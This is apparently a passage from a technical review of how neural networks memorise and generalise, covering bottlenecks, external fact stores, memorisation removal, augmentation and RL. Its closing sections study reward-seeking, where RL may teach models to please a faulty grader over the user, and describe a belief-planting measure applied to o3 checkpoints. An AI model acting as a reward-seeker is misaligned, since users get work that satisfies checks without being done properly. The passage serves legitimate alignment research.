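The task may also be easier than the switch to new systems suggests. For any smoothly moving system, the next point is roughly the last point plus the last change. A network that learned only this rule would do fairly well on new systems and new rotations, especially when the steps are small. The network could not continue a path using its own predictions as input, which would have been a stricter test of whether it had learned how the systems move. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a network could generalise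 in this way without a compressed code.

### Discrete codes

The bottlenecks described so far limit how much information gets through, but others limit its form. In a network with a discrete code, the bottleneck holds a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook. The encoder produces a vector, the network replaces it with the nearest one in the codebook, and the later layers receive only the replacement. A codebook with 1,024 entries lets through at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

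Because the same input always yields the same entry, the code's entropy equals its mutual information with the input. *Variational Information Bottleneck on Vector Quantized Autoencoders* (2018) describes a version of the bottleneck objective that penalises this entropy directly. The penalty encourages the network to use a few entries often and the others rarely. The replacement step, like the fraction code for weights, provides no gradient to follow, because a small change to the encoder usually leaves the chosen entry unchanged. A common solution is to calculate the gradient as if the replacement had not happened.

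The rounding may help after a shift. If a new camera makes every picture slightly darker, the encoder's output moves a little, but the nearest entry may stay the same, and the later layers then work exactly as they did in training. Without the rounding, the small error would pass through the network.

Rounding does harm when it removes a difference that matters. A network with entries for red, green, blue and yellow has to assign a purple shape to one of them, and no later layer can recover the difference. A discrete code also doesn't guarantee that its entries correspond to useful features. Abramov's pictures have three shapes and four colours, with the red circle withheld from training. A network that used one entry for shape and another for colour could represent the red circle as a new pair of familiar entries. But a single codebook with one entry for each combination in the training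 set would fit the training data equally well, and it would have no entry for the red circle.

### Passing on only comparisons

A relational bottleneck passes on comparisons between items but not the items themselves. For example, a network might see three symbols, such as ♣♥♣, and have to decide whether the first and last are the same. A simple design for this task works in three steps.

1. An encoder turns each symbol into a vector of length 1.
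2. The network multiplies each pair of vectors together (a dot product). The result is 1 if the two vectors are identical and lower if they differ.
3. The final layers receive only the three results, for the first and second symbols, the first and third, and the second and third.

For ♣♥♣ the results might be 0.1, 1 and 0.1. For ♦♠♦, whose symbols the network has never seen, they might be −0.2, 1 and −0.2. The final layers have learned to output "yes" when the middle result is 1, so their output is correct again. They can't learn anything about clubs, because no information about clubs reaches them.

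We can calculate the limit if we simplify each comparison to "same" or "different". With 100 symbols there are a million possible sequences of three, so identifying one takes about 20 bits. Identifying the pattern of sameness takes only 2.3 bits, because there are five possibilities: all three alike, all three different, or one of the three pairs alike. A network that answers correctly for all five patterns will then be right for every sequence of symbols, familiar or new, as long as the encoder gives different symbols different vectors.

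A plain Transformer has no such guarantee. It also compares its inputs, in a step called attention, but uses the results to decide how much of each symbol's own vector to pass on. The later layers can therefore memorise that ♣♥♣ means "yes". A symbol that never appeared in training keeps its random initial vector, and the training loss doesn't determine what the network does with it.

Taylor Webb, Ishan Sinha and Jonathan Cohen tested a more elaborate design in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (2021). Their network stores each item's vector in a memory next to a separate label. It compares each new item with the stored vectors and passes on only the labels of those that match, so the part that learns the rule never receives the items themselves. After training on a few symbols, the network applied rules such as "same or different" to symbols it had not seen with nearly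 perfect accuracy, and it outperformed several other designs, including a Transformer.

The main objection is that the designer has supplied the abstraction. In the simple design, the final layers choose a yes-or-no answer for each of five patterns, so they can learn only 2⁵ = 32 rules. Without the bottleneck, there are 2 to the power of a million possible rules for the million sequences. The designer does nearly all of this narrowing before training starts, by deciding that only sameness matters. Training then needs only a few examples to find the right rule among the 32. Glowacki gave the same kind of help by penalising changes under boosts.

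The decision can also be wrong for the task. If the question were whether the first symbol is a heart, ♥♣♥ and ♣♥♣ would produce the same three comparison results, and the network could not tell them apart however long it trained. Language includes questions of comparison, such as whether two names refer to the same person, and other questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. A general-purpose network would need a second path that carries the items themselves, and it could then use that path to memorise the sequences again.

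## Keeping language models from memorising

A relational bottleneck does not suit a general-purpose language model, so several research groups have instead tried to control what the model stores. Most of them want to protect privacy and copyright, or to make facts easier to correct, but their methods are also relevant to whether a model that stores less will generalise better.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

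In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy suggested that AI agents might do better with less knowledge. He argues that training a model to predict internet text gives it knowledge and, as an unrelated effect, develops general methods, such as continuing a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. He thinks the knowledge is probably holding models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet.

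Karpathy points out that nobody can recite a long string of random numbers after reading it once, whereas a language model can sometimes reproduce one after training on it once or twice. He considers people's poor memory an advantage because it forces them to look for general patterns. Patel adds that small children, who later remember nothing of their first years, are extremely good at learning languages.

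The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's own example on his weblog. While writing nanochat, a project with an unusual structure, Karpathy found that the coding models of the time kept misinterpreting it because they had memorised the typical way of doing things. For instance, they tried to add a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own code. The usual pattern acted as a shortcut, since it predicts the next line in most programs but not in this one.

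He wants a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the general methods and loses most of the facts. He guesses that a billion parameters could be enough. Such a model would recognise when it lacked a fact and look it up. He thinks the largest models are so big mainly because most internet text is junk, and compressing it takes a lot of memory. He would use existing models to clean up the training data, then probably train the small model to imitate a larger one. But he would keep some basic knowledge in the model, because one that had to look everything up couldn't reason on its own.

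The comparison with people is weak evidence, since people differ from language models in much more than memory. Earlier in the same interview, Karpathy says he is hesitant to take inspiration from brains, because evolution produced them by a very different process. His claim that knowledge and general methods are unrelated is easier to test, and several experiments are relevant to it.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

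Ordinary training adds up the cross-entropy loss on every token of a text. A token-skipping loss leaves some tokens out of the sum. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but training does not reward it for predicting them.

One option is to skip random tokens during training, which makes exact recitation harder. If a developer skips 12 of the 48 tokens in a passage, and the model has an even chance of guessing each one from the context, it will recite the whole passage on average only once in 2¹² = 4,096 attempts, even if it has memorised all the other tokens. The developer has to skip the same tokens whenever the passage appears, or the model will eventually train on all of them.

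Random skipping does much less to stop a model from learning facts. A birth date that the loss skips in one article probably appears in others where the loss includes it. To keep facts out of the weights, a developer has to skip the tokens that state them wherever they occur, and give the model another way to find the facts.

### Moving facts to an external store

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) uses a database to keep a language model from memorising specific facts. Its example is a sentence about Napoleon's birth. The model should keep in its weights the general knowledge that people are born on some date and in some place, because this helps with many other sentences. The date 15 August 1769 helps with very few, so it should go in the database.

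OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model learned from these examples and marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million entries. Each entry links an entity and a relation to a value, such as Napoleon and "birth date" to 15 August 1769. The researchers inserted a database request before each marked fact in the training text. They trained the model to predict the request but left the returned value out of the loss. When the trained model writes a request, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value, and the model continues from there.

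The 382-million-parameter model scored 31.9% on FactScore, which measures the share of statements in a model's short biographies that a trusted source supports. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%, and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. The first model's score fell to 12.8% when its database was switched off.

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, removed the written request. Their model instead produces a marker, and the model's internal values at that point serve as the search query. The store can hold any short piece of text, whereas the earlier database could hold only facts in the form of entity, relation and value. They trained models with 360 million parameters on 90 billion tokens of web text and gave the new model a store of about 240 million facts from Wikipedia. The scores are out of 100.

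| Test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (lesser-known subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The SimpleQA score is about the same as that of GPT-4o mini, a commercial OpenAI model. The model without its store did worse than the ordinary one on every test except FactScore, so training had kept many facts out of its weights.

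That makes these models a rough version of what Karpathy proposes. If stored knowledge holds models back, these ones should have better general abilities, but both teams found that language understanding stayed about the same. Both used standard tests, which Zhao and colleagues ran only to check that nothing had got worse. They leave complex reasoning as an open challenge. Neither team tested unfamiliar kinds of problem, so a benefit there is possible, but there is no sign of one so far.

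The gains on factual questions are not evidence for Karpathy's idea either, because the ordinary models couldn't look facts up. Zhao and colleagues also gave an ordinary model with 355 million parameters the four most relevant Wikipedia articles with each prompt. It scored 75.8% on T-REx and 20.1% on FactScore, compared with 58.7% and 23.9% for their own model of that size. Looking facts up can therefore help an ordinary model too. A fairer test would give both kinds of model the same facts and compare them on problems unlike their training data.

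Feldman and colleagues came closest to an OOD test when they trained some models only on the standard English Wikipedia and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which covers much of the same material in plainer language. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was 14.0 for the ordinary model with 360 million parameters and 10.5 for the one with a store. But the researchers chose this test because the store probably contained the facts. On general web text, a store built only from Wikipedia worked poorly, and adding facts from web pages improved the predictions substantially.

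### Confining memorised text to removable units

A developer can also let a model memorise and delete the memories afterwards. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, began by showing that this is difficult with an ordinary model. They trained one on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times, then tried to find and delete the units responsible for the repeated stories. This worked fairly well when the repeated text was a string of random tokens, but with ordinary stories it either left much of the memory in place or damaged the model's predictions on new stories.

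The likely reason is that the model reproduces a memorised story with the same units it uses to predict any story. Ghosal and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network, gradient descent favours this overlap because sharing units requires smaller weights. A bias towards small weights helps remove memorising circuits in grokking, but here it makes memorised text harder to separate from general ability.

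The researchers first tried a strict division in which repeated stories could change only the memory units and all other text could change only the general units. This made predictions on new stories worse, because the general units learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memory units then did further damage, because the general units had adapted to their presence.

In the method that worked, 70% of the units in certain layers are shared, meaning they are always active. The other 30% form a pool, and each story's identifier switches on the same part of the pool every time the story appears. The shared units and the active part of the pool both learn from the story. Patterns common to many stories build up in the shared units, while the details of a single story tend to fade there because training on other stories overwrites them. Those details last longer in the pool, where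 each unit is active for fewer stories. After training, the developer deletes the pool.

With the pool deleted, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data. On the repeated stories, the ordinary model's loss was almost zero, while this model's loss was about two thirds of what it would have been without any memorisation. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of web text and repeated stories, the method closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, without worsening predictions on new stories.

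These experiments are evidence against a simple trade-off between memorising and generalising. The ordinary model predicted new stories better when its training included the repeated ones, even though it memorised them. Deleting the memories preserved that benefit but did not increase it. The new stories came from the same collection as the repeated ones, so the experiments did not test out-of-distribution generalisation. The method needs labels showing which passages are repeats, although it still worked when up to 10% of the labels were wrong.

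### Limiting the fit to unpredictable tokens

If eight words are equally likely to come next in a text, the next word has an entropy of 3 bits. A model whose loss on such words is consistently below 3 bits has memorised which ones came next.

Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, propose lowering the loss on each token only as far as its entropy. Their training objective is the sum over all tokens of

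|loss on the token − estimated entropy of the token|

In the example, raising the probability of the right word from 1/100 to 1/8 lowers this total, but raising it further to 1 increases the total again. The estimates come from a second network built to compress text. The entropy of a token is the number of bits needed to encode the passage up to and including that token, minus the number needed without it.

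They offer a proof that if the training loss falls below the entropy of the text, the loss on unseen text must rise above the entropy by at least as much. This bound is too strong for a finite training set. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely sentences, so that the entropy is 10 bits, and the model memorises a single training sentence. It can give that sentence a probability of 1/2 and divide the other half equally among the rest. The training loss is then 1 bit, which is 9 below the entropy, but the loss on any other sentence is about 11 bits, which is only 1 above the entropy rather than the 9 or more that the proof requires. The proof also assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so it would not cover OOD inputs in any case.

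The experiment trained a model with about 75 million parameters on only about 50 million tokens of web text, a combination that leads to severe overfitting. At the best point in training, the held-out loss was 3.515 with the ordinary objective and 3.364 with the new one. With dropout, the losses were 3.440 and 3.280. A reduction of 0.15 means the model gives the right token about 16% more probability on a typical prediction. The held-out text was the same kind of text as the training data. Part of the gain may come from the network that supplied the entropy estimates, because its estimates can carry information from any additional text it trained on.

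### Goodfire's curvature edit

The most direct evidence on whether models can reason without memorised material comes from the company Goodfire. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) took trained models and removed the parts of their weights that seemed to support memorisation.

They looked for these parts by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change to the weights along them stops the model reciting it. These directions differ from passage to passage, so each one matters to very few examples and has low curvature when averaged over many. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 2 for all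 1,000. The averages are 0.1 and 2. Low average curvature therefore suggests that few examples depend on a direction. The edit has four steps.

1. Run the model on a sample of its training text, about 20 million tokens in the main experiment. For each table of weights, record the inputs that reach it and the gradients of the loss at its outputs.
2. Find the main directions v₁, v₂, … in which the inputs vary, with strengths μ₁, μ₂, …, and the main directions u₁, u₂, … of the gradients, with strengths λ₁, λ₂, ….
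3. Rewrite the table as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions uᵢ and vⱼ. The average curvature of a component is approximately λᵢ × μⱼ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

For example, if the gradient strengths are 4 and 1 and the input strengths are 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. At a 60% threshold, the edit keeps only the first component, which accounts for 12 of the total curvature of 20.

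The researchers applied the edit to three layers of OLMo 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. They collected passages that the model could continue word for word. After the edit, it could still do so for 3.4% of the passages from its training data and 16.1% of a set of famous quotations. With a competing method, which needs a list of passages to forget, the figures were 6.0% and 60.0%. The edit doesn't need such a list, although the researchers used known memorised passages to choose the layers and the threshold.

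Curvature may not be essential for removing recitation. After a simpler edit, which removed the smallest components of the weights without measuring curvature, the model still recited 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. Both edits also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8 after the curvature edit and to 22.5 after the simpler one.

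Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited model on a range of tasks and compared its accuracy with that of the original.

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on true-or-false expressions and from 56.4% to 60.8% on puzzles about the order of three objects. But it fell from 32.8% to 30.4% on the same kind of puzzle with seven objects, and from 70.8% to 62.4% on following directions. The average over all 27 tasks in that collection, which includes some arithmetic and counting, fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. The edit left logical reasoning mostly intact, but there is little evidence that memorised material had been impairing it.

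The researchers used the same edit on an image classifier. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after giving 10% of the training pictures random labels, which the network could only memorise. After the edit, the network reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct label for 66.5% of those pictures, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on validation pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

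Removing memorised material clearly improved generalisation here, but the material was deliberately wrong. The same type of network reached 77.2% when it trained with no random labels, so the edit recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to those labels. The validation pictures were also of the same kind as the training pictures. None of the experiments with language models or images compared performance before and after a deliberate shift in the data.

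Editing a finished model is also different from constraining its training. OLMo 2 was free to memorise throughout its training, and it may have needed to, since memorised examples can help a network learn a rare rule, as Huang and colleagues argue. Logical reasoning survived the edit, so the finished model can reason without the deleted components, but this doesn't show that it could have learned to reason without them. The only finding about training is that image networks trained with more weight decay generally had a sharper separation between the components active on memorised pictures and those active on other pictures.

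### Whether reasoning needs stored facts

The loss of arithmetic is the main difficulty for Karpathy's proposal. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the edited model's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit would not have caused this kind of damage if knowledge and general methods were unrelated.

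Goodfire compares the result to people's reliance on multiplication tables. The model may have stored many small sums and lost them in the edit. But Merullo and colleagues point out that the deleted components might instead have contained a precise and sophisticated method for arithmetic. The edit removes components that few examples in the sample depend on, and most text contains no sums, so this measure can't distinguish a rarely used rule from a memory. Huang and colleagues' small networks failed to learn rare rules for a similar reason. Factual recall followed a similar pattern, with accuracy hardly changing for the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but falling by 78% for the heads of companies.

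Karpathy would reply that a model can look facts up, and the results of the edit offer some support for this. After the edit, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model answered from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the relevant article was in the prompt. A calculator would similarly have fixed the sum about sheep. There is also reason to expect text in the prompt to be more reliable than memory. Patel calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has only about 0.07 bits of weights for each training token, but holds about 320 kilobytes of internal values for each token in its prompt. Karpathy likens the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the prompt to working memory.

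Smaller models should gain more from moving facts out of their weights. The capital cities were too much for Barron and White's smallest network, while the rules-and-facts model suggests that a network with enough capacity can store facts without losing the rule.

A model that looks things up must also recognise when it needs a fact and search for the right one. Feldman and colleagues found that forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so their model often failed to consult the store when it should have. Most of its mistakes on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact, even though it is clear from a PopQA question which fact is needed. In many other problems, it isn't clear. A doctor who has never learned that a certain drug can cause a cough has no reason to look it up when a patient who takes it starts coughing. Karpathy would leave basic knowledge in the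 model and remove esoteric knowledge, but an unfamiliar problem may require that esoteric knowledge.

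## Harder and more varied training

A developer can change a network's training examples, rather than its capacity, so that memorised answers and easy cues often fail. The network then has to learn something that works more often, and what it learns depends on which cues the changes disrupt.

### Making cues unreliable

| Change to training | What the network can no longer rely on | Shift it should help with |
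|---|---|---|
| Dropout | any single internal unit | inputs on which some learned features fail |
| Masking | any one part of a picture or text | partly hidden objects |
| Altered pictures | whatever the alteration changes, such as texture | new cameras and styles |
| Adversarial examples | faint patterns of pixels | noise, and pictures altered to fool the network |
| Randomised simulators | the look and physics of one simulator | the move from simulation to the real world |

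Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. Dropout removes units at random during training to stop them from relying on particular other units. It leaves every cue in the data, so the network can still rely on a shortcut that many units record. If 20 units all record the background colour, and dropout removes each with probability 1/2, it removes all 20 together only about once in a million steps. This may be why dropout had so little effect in the experiments of Shah and colleagues and of Teney and colleagues, where one feature dominated the rest.

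Masking removes part of the input. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues trained a network to fill in hidden patches of photographs. With a tenth of each picture hidden, the network could mostly copy from neighbouring patches, but with three quarters hidden it had to use more of what the picture showed. A simple classifier using the network's internal values reached 73.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs after training with three quarters hidden, compared with 54.6% after training with a tenth hidden.

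Masking helps with some kinds of shift but not others. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) tested networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. One network misclassified 26.9% of them after ordinary training and 26.8% after training with a random square of each picture blanked out. Training on pictures with missing squares doesn't prepare a network for blur. AugMix blends several randomly distorted versions of each picture and penalises the network if its answers for them disagree. It reduced the errors to 11.2%, although the training distortions excluded the types of damage used in the test.

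In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tried to make networks rely less on texture. They repainted photographs in the styles of random paintings, which kept the outlines of objects but replaced their textures. They then tested networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 22% matched the shape for a network trained on ordinary photographs, and 81% did for one trained on the repainted pictures. But the second network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60.2%, against 76.1% for the first. It was also no better on damaged pictures, so relying on shape was evidently not enough for robustness to damage. Compared with training on ordinary photographs alone, training on both ordinary and repainted photographs reduced errors on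 damaged pictures by about a tenth and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 1.5 points.

Adversarial training chooses the alteration that does the most harm. For a picture x with the answer y, it minimises

the largest value of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ in which no pixel moves by more than ε

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues approximated this maximum by taking several steps up the gradient of the loss before each weight update. With ε at about 3% of the brightness range, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. They also found that the harder task needed a larger network. On handwritten digits, a small network trained against strong attacks gave every picture the same label.

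The loss elsewhere can be much larger than 8 points. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with severely reduced contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Both adversarial training and training with random noise helped against noise and blur but hurt under fog and low contrast. Both methods disturb mainly the fine detail, so the network learns to use broad, gradual patterns instead, which fog and low contrast weaken. Making one cue unreliable during training leads the network to depend on another, which helps only if the second cue is still reliable in the new data.

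Simulators let a developer vary many things at once. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, OpenAI (2018) trained a network entirely in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand, varying the friction, masses, sensor noise and other features between attempts. On the physical hand, the network managed a median of 13 rotations in a row before failing. The median was 0 for a network trained without any variation and 2 for one trained with everything varied except the physics. Training with full variation took roughly 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about 3 for training without any.

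The network controlling the hand also had a memory, and the researchers could often work out from its internal values whether the current block was larger or smaller than average. So varied training had taught it to estimate the conditions it was in and act on the estimate, rather than simply to ignore the block's size. This is a more general skill than any fixed way of turning a block.

### How many tasks make a general solution

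Variety can apply to the task as well as to the input. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) counted how many tasks a network needs before it stops treating them as a list, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a set of eight hidden numbers, w₁ to w₈. The network receives up to 16 examples of the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

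and has to predict y for a new input. It is never told the hidden numbers, and its weights don't change while it reads the examples.

Two methods would work in training. One stores the eight numbers for every training task and averages these sets, giving more weight to those that better fit the examples. The other is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the eight numbers directly from the examples. With M training tasks, the first method stores 8M numbers, while the formula stays the same however large M becomes. The first method is the best possible for the training tasks but useless for a new task unlike any it has stored.

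The researchers trained Transformers on different numbers of tasks, M, and tested them on new ones. With few training tasks, the networks made predictions like those from the stored list. Above around 2¹⁴ (16,384) training tasks, their predictions on new tasks closely matched those of ridge regression.

The switch is more likely to come from the way training distributes its updates than from a lack of space. Every example improves the formula, but the network's record of a task improves only when that task comes up, so each record gets a smaller share of the updates as M grows. The network had enough space for the list, since 16,384 tasks take about a million bits at 8 bits per number, and its roughly 1.6 million parameters could store over 5 million bits by Morris and colleagues' figure.

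The new tasks came from the same bell curve as the training tasks, so this is generalisation to new examples of the same kind. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested generalisation to a different range of tasks. They treated the hidden numbers as a direction in space and drew the training tasks from only part of the range of directions. Networks trained on a narrow range could handle new tasks within it but failed outside it. Networks trained on a wide enough range could handle every direction, including those far from any training task. The spread of the training tasks therefore matters as well as their number, in line with what Uselis and colleagues found for images.

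### Lake and Baroni's changing grammars

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used varied training to teach a network to combine words. In an invented language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "do the previous thing three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. The network is given a few phrases with their meanings and has to interpret new ones.

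Ordinary training would use one artificial language, and the network could memorise what each word means. Lake and Baroni instead used 100,000 episodes, each with a new randomly generated grammar, so that "dax" might mean red in one and green in the next. Memorised meanings don't carry over, so to succeed in every episode the network has to infer the meanings from that episode's examples and combine them. The network was a standard Transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, and nothing in its design enforced this procedure.

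On a grammar it had not seen, the network answered correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for 25 people who did the same task. The resemblance to people is partly deliberate, because the training included typical human mistakes. On two established tests of new combinations, the same method brought the error rate below 1% when a known word had to be used in a familiar kind of phrase where it had not appeared before.

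However, the network got everything wrong when the correct outputs were longer than those in training, or when the sentences had one of three unfamiliar structures. Random grammars change the meanings of words from one episode to the next, so the network learned to handle those changes, but the episodes didn't train it to produce longer outputs. Lake and Baroni produced a strong abstraction, but it covers only the dimension they varied, much as robustness to noise did not extend to fog.

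### Copying answers and trying them

In the methods described so far, the developer chooses how the training data varies, but in reinforcement learning (RL) some of the variety comes from the network's own attempts. A grader scores these attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the network to reproduce worked answers.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using a model that handles both text and pictures. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in one test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". Two further tests changed the images, from black suits to red ones and from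 New York to other cities. The figures are success rates on the changed tasks.

| Change after training | Before training | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, scenes as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, scenes as pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
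| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse on every shift, while reinforcement learning (RL) made it better, although it still scored only 15% on the card game. Besides using a different source of answers, RL let the model revise wrong attempts after feedback, and the benefit depended on this. Accuracy under changed rules rose by 6.0 points with ten attempts per problem, but by only 0.5 with one. RL also needed a short period of fine-tuning first, because without it the model didn't follow instructions well enough to earn any reward.

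In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the failure to fine-tuning with instructions that never varied. A model that always reads "jacks count as 10" can ignore that sentence, so it keeps counting jacks as 10 when the sentence changes. When the instructions varied during fine-tuning, the models followed new ones and did no worse on the original task. Adding written reasoning to the worked answers helped with harder problems, such as hands of five cards. Fine-tuning with both changes matched or beat reinforcement learning.

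Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* that out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined, and that reinforcement learning mostly restored what had been lost. On this evidence, Chu and colleagues' title is too strong. Fine-tuning on narrow data for too long reduces OOD accuracy, and varying the instructions or stopping earlier can prevent much of the loss.

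### Which general strategy wins

Varied training favours methods that work across all the tasks. In the regression experiment only one general method was worth learning, but a language model that trains on thousands of graded tasks could learn several. One is to work out what the user wants, and another, called reward-seeking, is to work out what the grader rewards. These two methods give the same answers whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

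A simple equation describes how reinforcement learning spreads such habits. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts show some trait, and that attempts with the trait earn an average reward of A while the others earn B. In its simplest form, the Price equation, borrowed from evolutionary biology, makes the change in p proportional to

p(1 − p)(A − B)

If A is 0.7 and B is 0.5, the trait spreads about 25 times as fast when half the attempts show it as when one in a hundred does. This can happen even if the reward doesn't measure the trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with a small artificial learner whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that happened to accompany good actions became more common, one that accompanied poor actions became rarer, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no available action showed could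 not spread, as the equation implies for p = 0. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise includes a model's prior inclinations in its account of which patterns of thought training selects.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues extend this kind of analysis by breaking down the change in a trait into separate training pressures. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The reasoning resembles the case for ridge regression. Suppose a developer has enough compute for a million attempts, split evenly among environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be practised in 100,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in only 100 if there are 10,000. A strategy that carries over perfectly can be practised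 in all million attempts in either case.

*Physics of RL*, an online essay, describes a toy model in which each attempt either includes reasoning about reward (reward-seeking) or uses a skill specific to the environment. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, but the one that earns more reward early on gets more practice. Practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. In simulations, adding environments made reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even when it was initially very rare. The number of environments needed grew as a power of that initial rarity.

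This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. The mathematical model also treats the two kinds of skill as unrelated, which the essay calls unrealistic. One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over well and isn't reward-seeking. The main weakness in the argument is that the mathematics favours any general strategy, including careful reasoning and a real effort to help the user, so it doesn't show that reward-seeking in particular wins. Reward-seeking needs a further advantage over these strategies, and it has one wherever a grader is faulty, because a model that studies the grader then scores higher than one that does the task properly.

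Factors besides generality affect what an agent learns to pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 task sequences and observed them in over 250 out-of-distribution environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalised.

### Measuring whose side a model takes

A reward-seeker can't be identified by its ordinary behaviour if the grader and the user want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about each party. They made two copies of a model and trained each on about 20 million tokens of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents stated that graders prefer single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer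 double ones. For the other, they stated the reverse. The measure is

(share of code with single marks in the first copy) − (share in the second)

A positive figure means the model's output favours the grader's preferences over the user's. The documents have to mention both parties, because a model given documents about only the grader may treat the grader's preferences as the users' too. To check the measure, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party, and on short programming tasks the measure identified the right party each time.

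They then applied it to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a single RL run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The checkpoints' preferences changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader.

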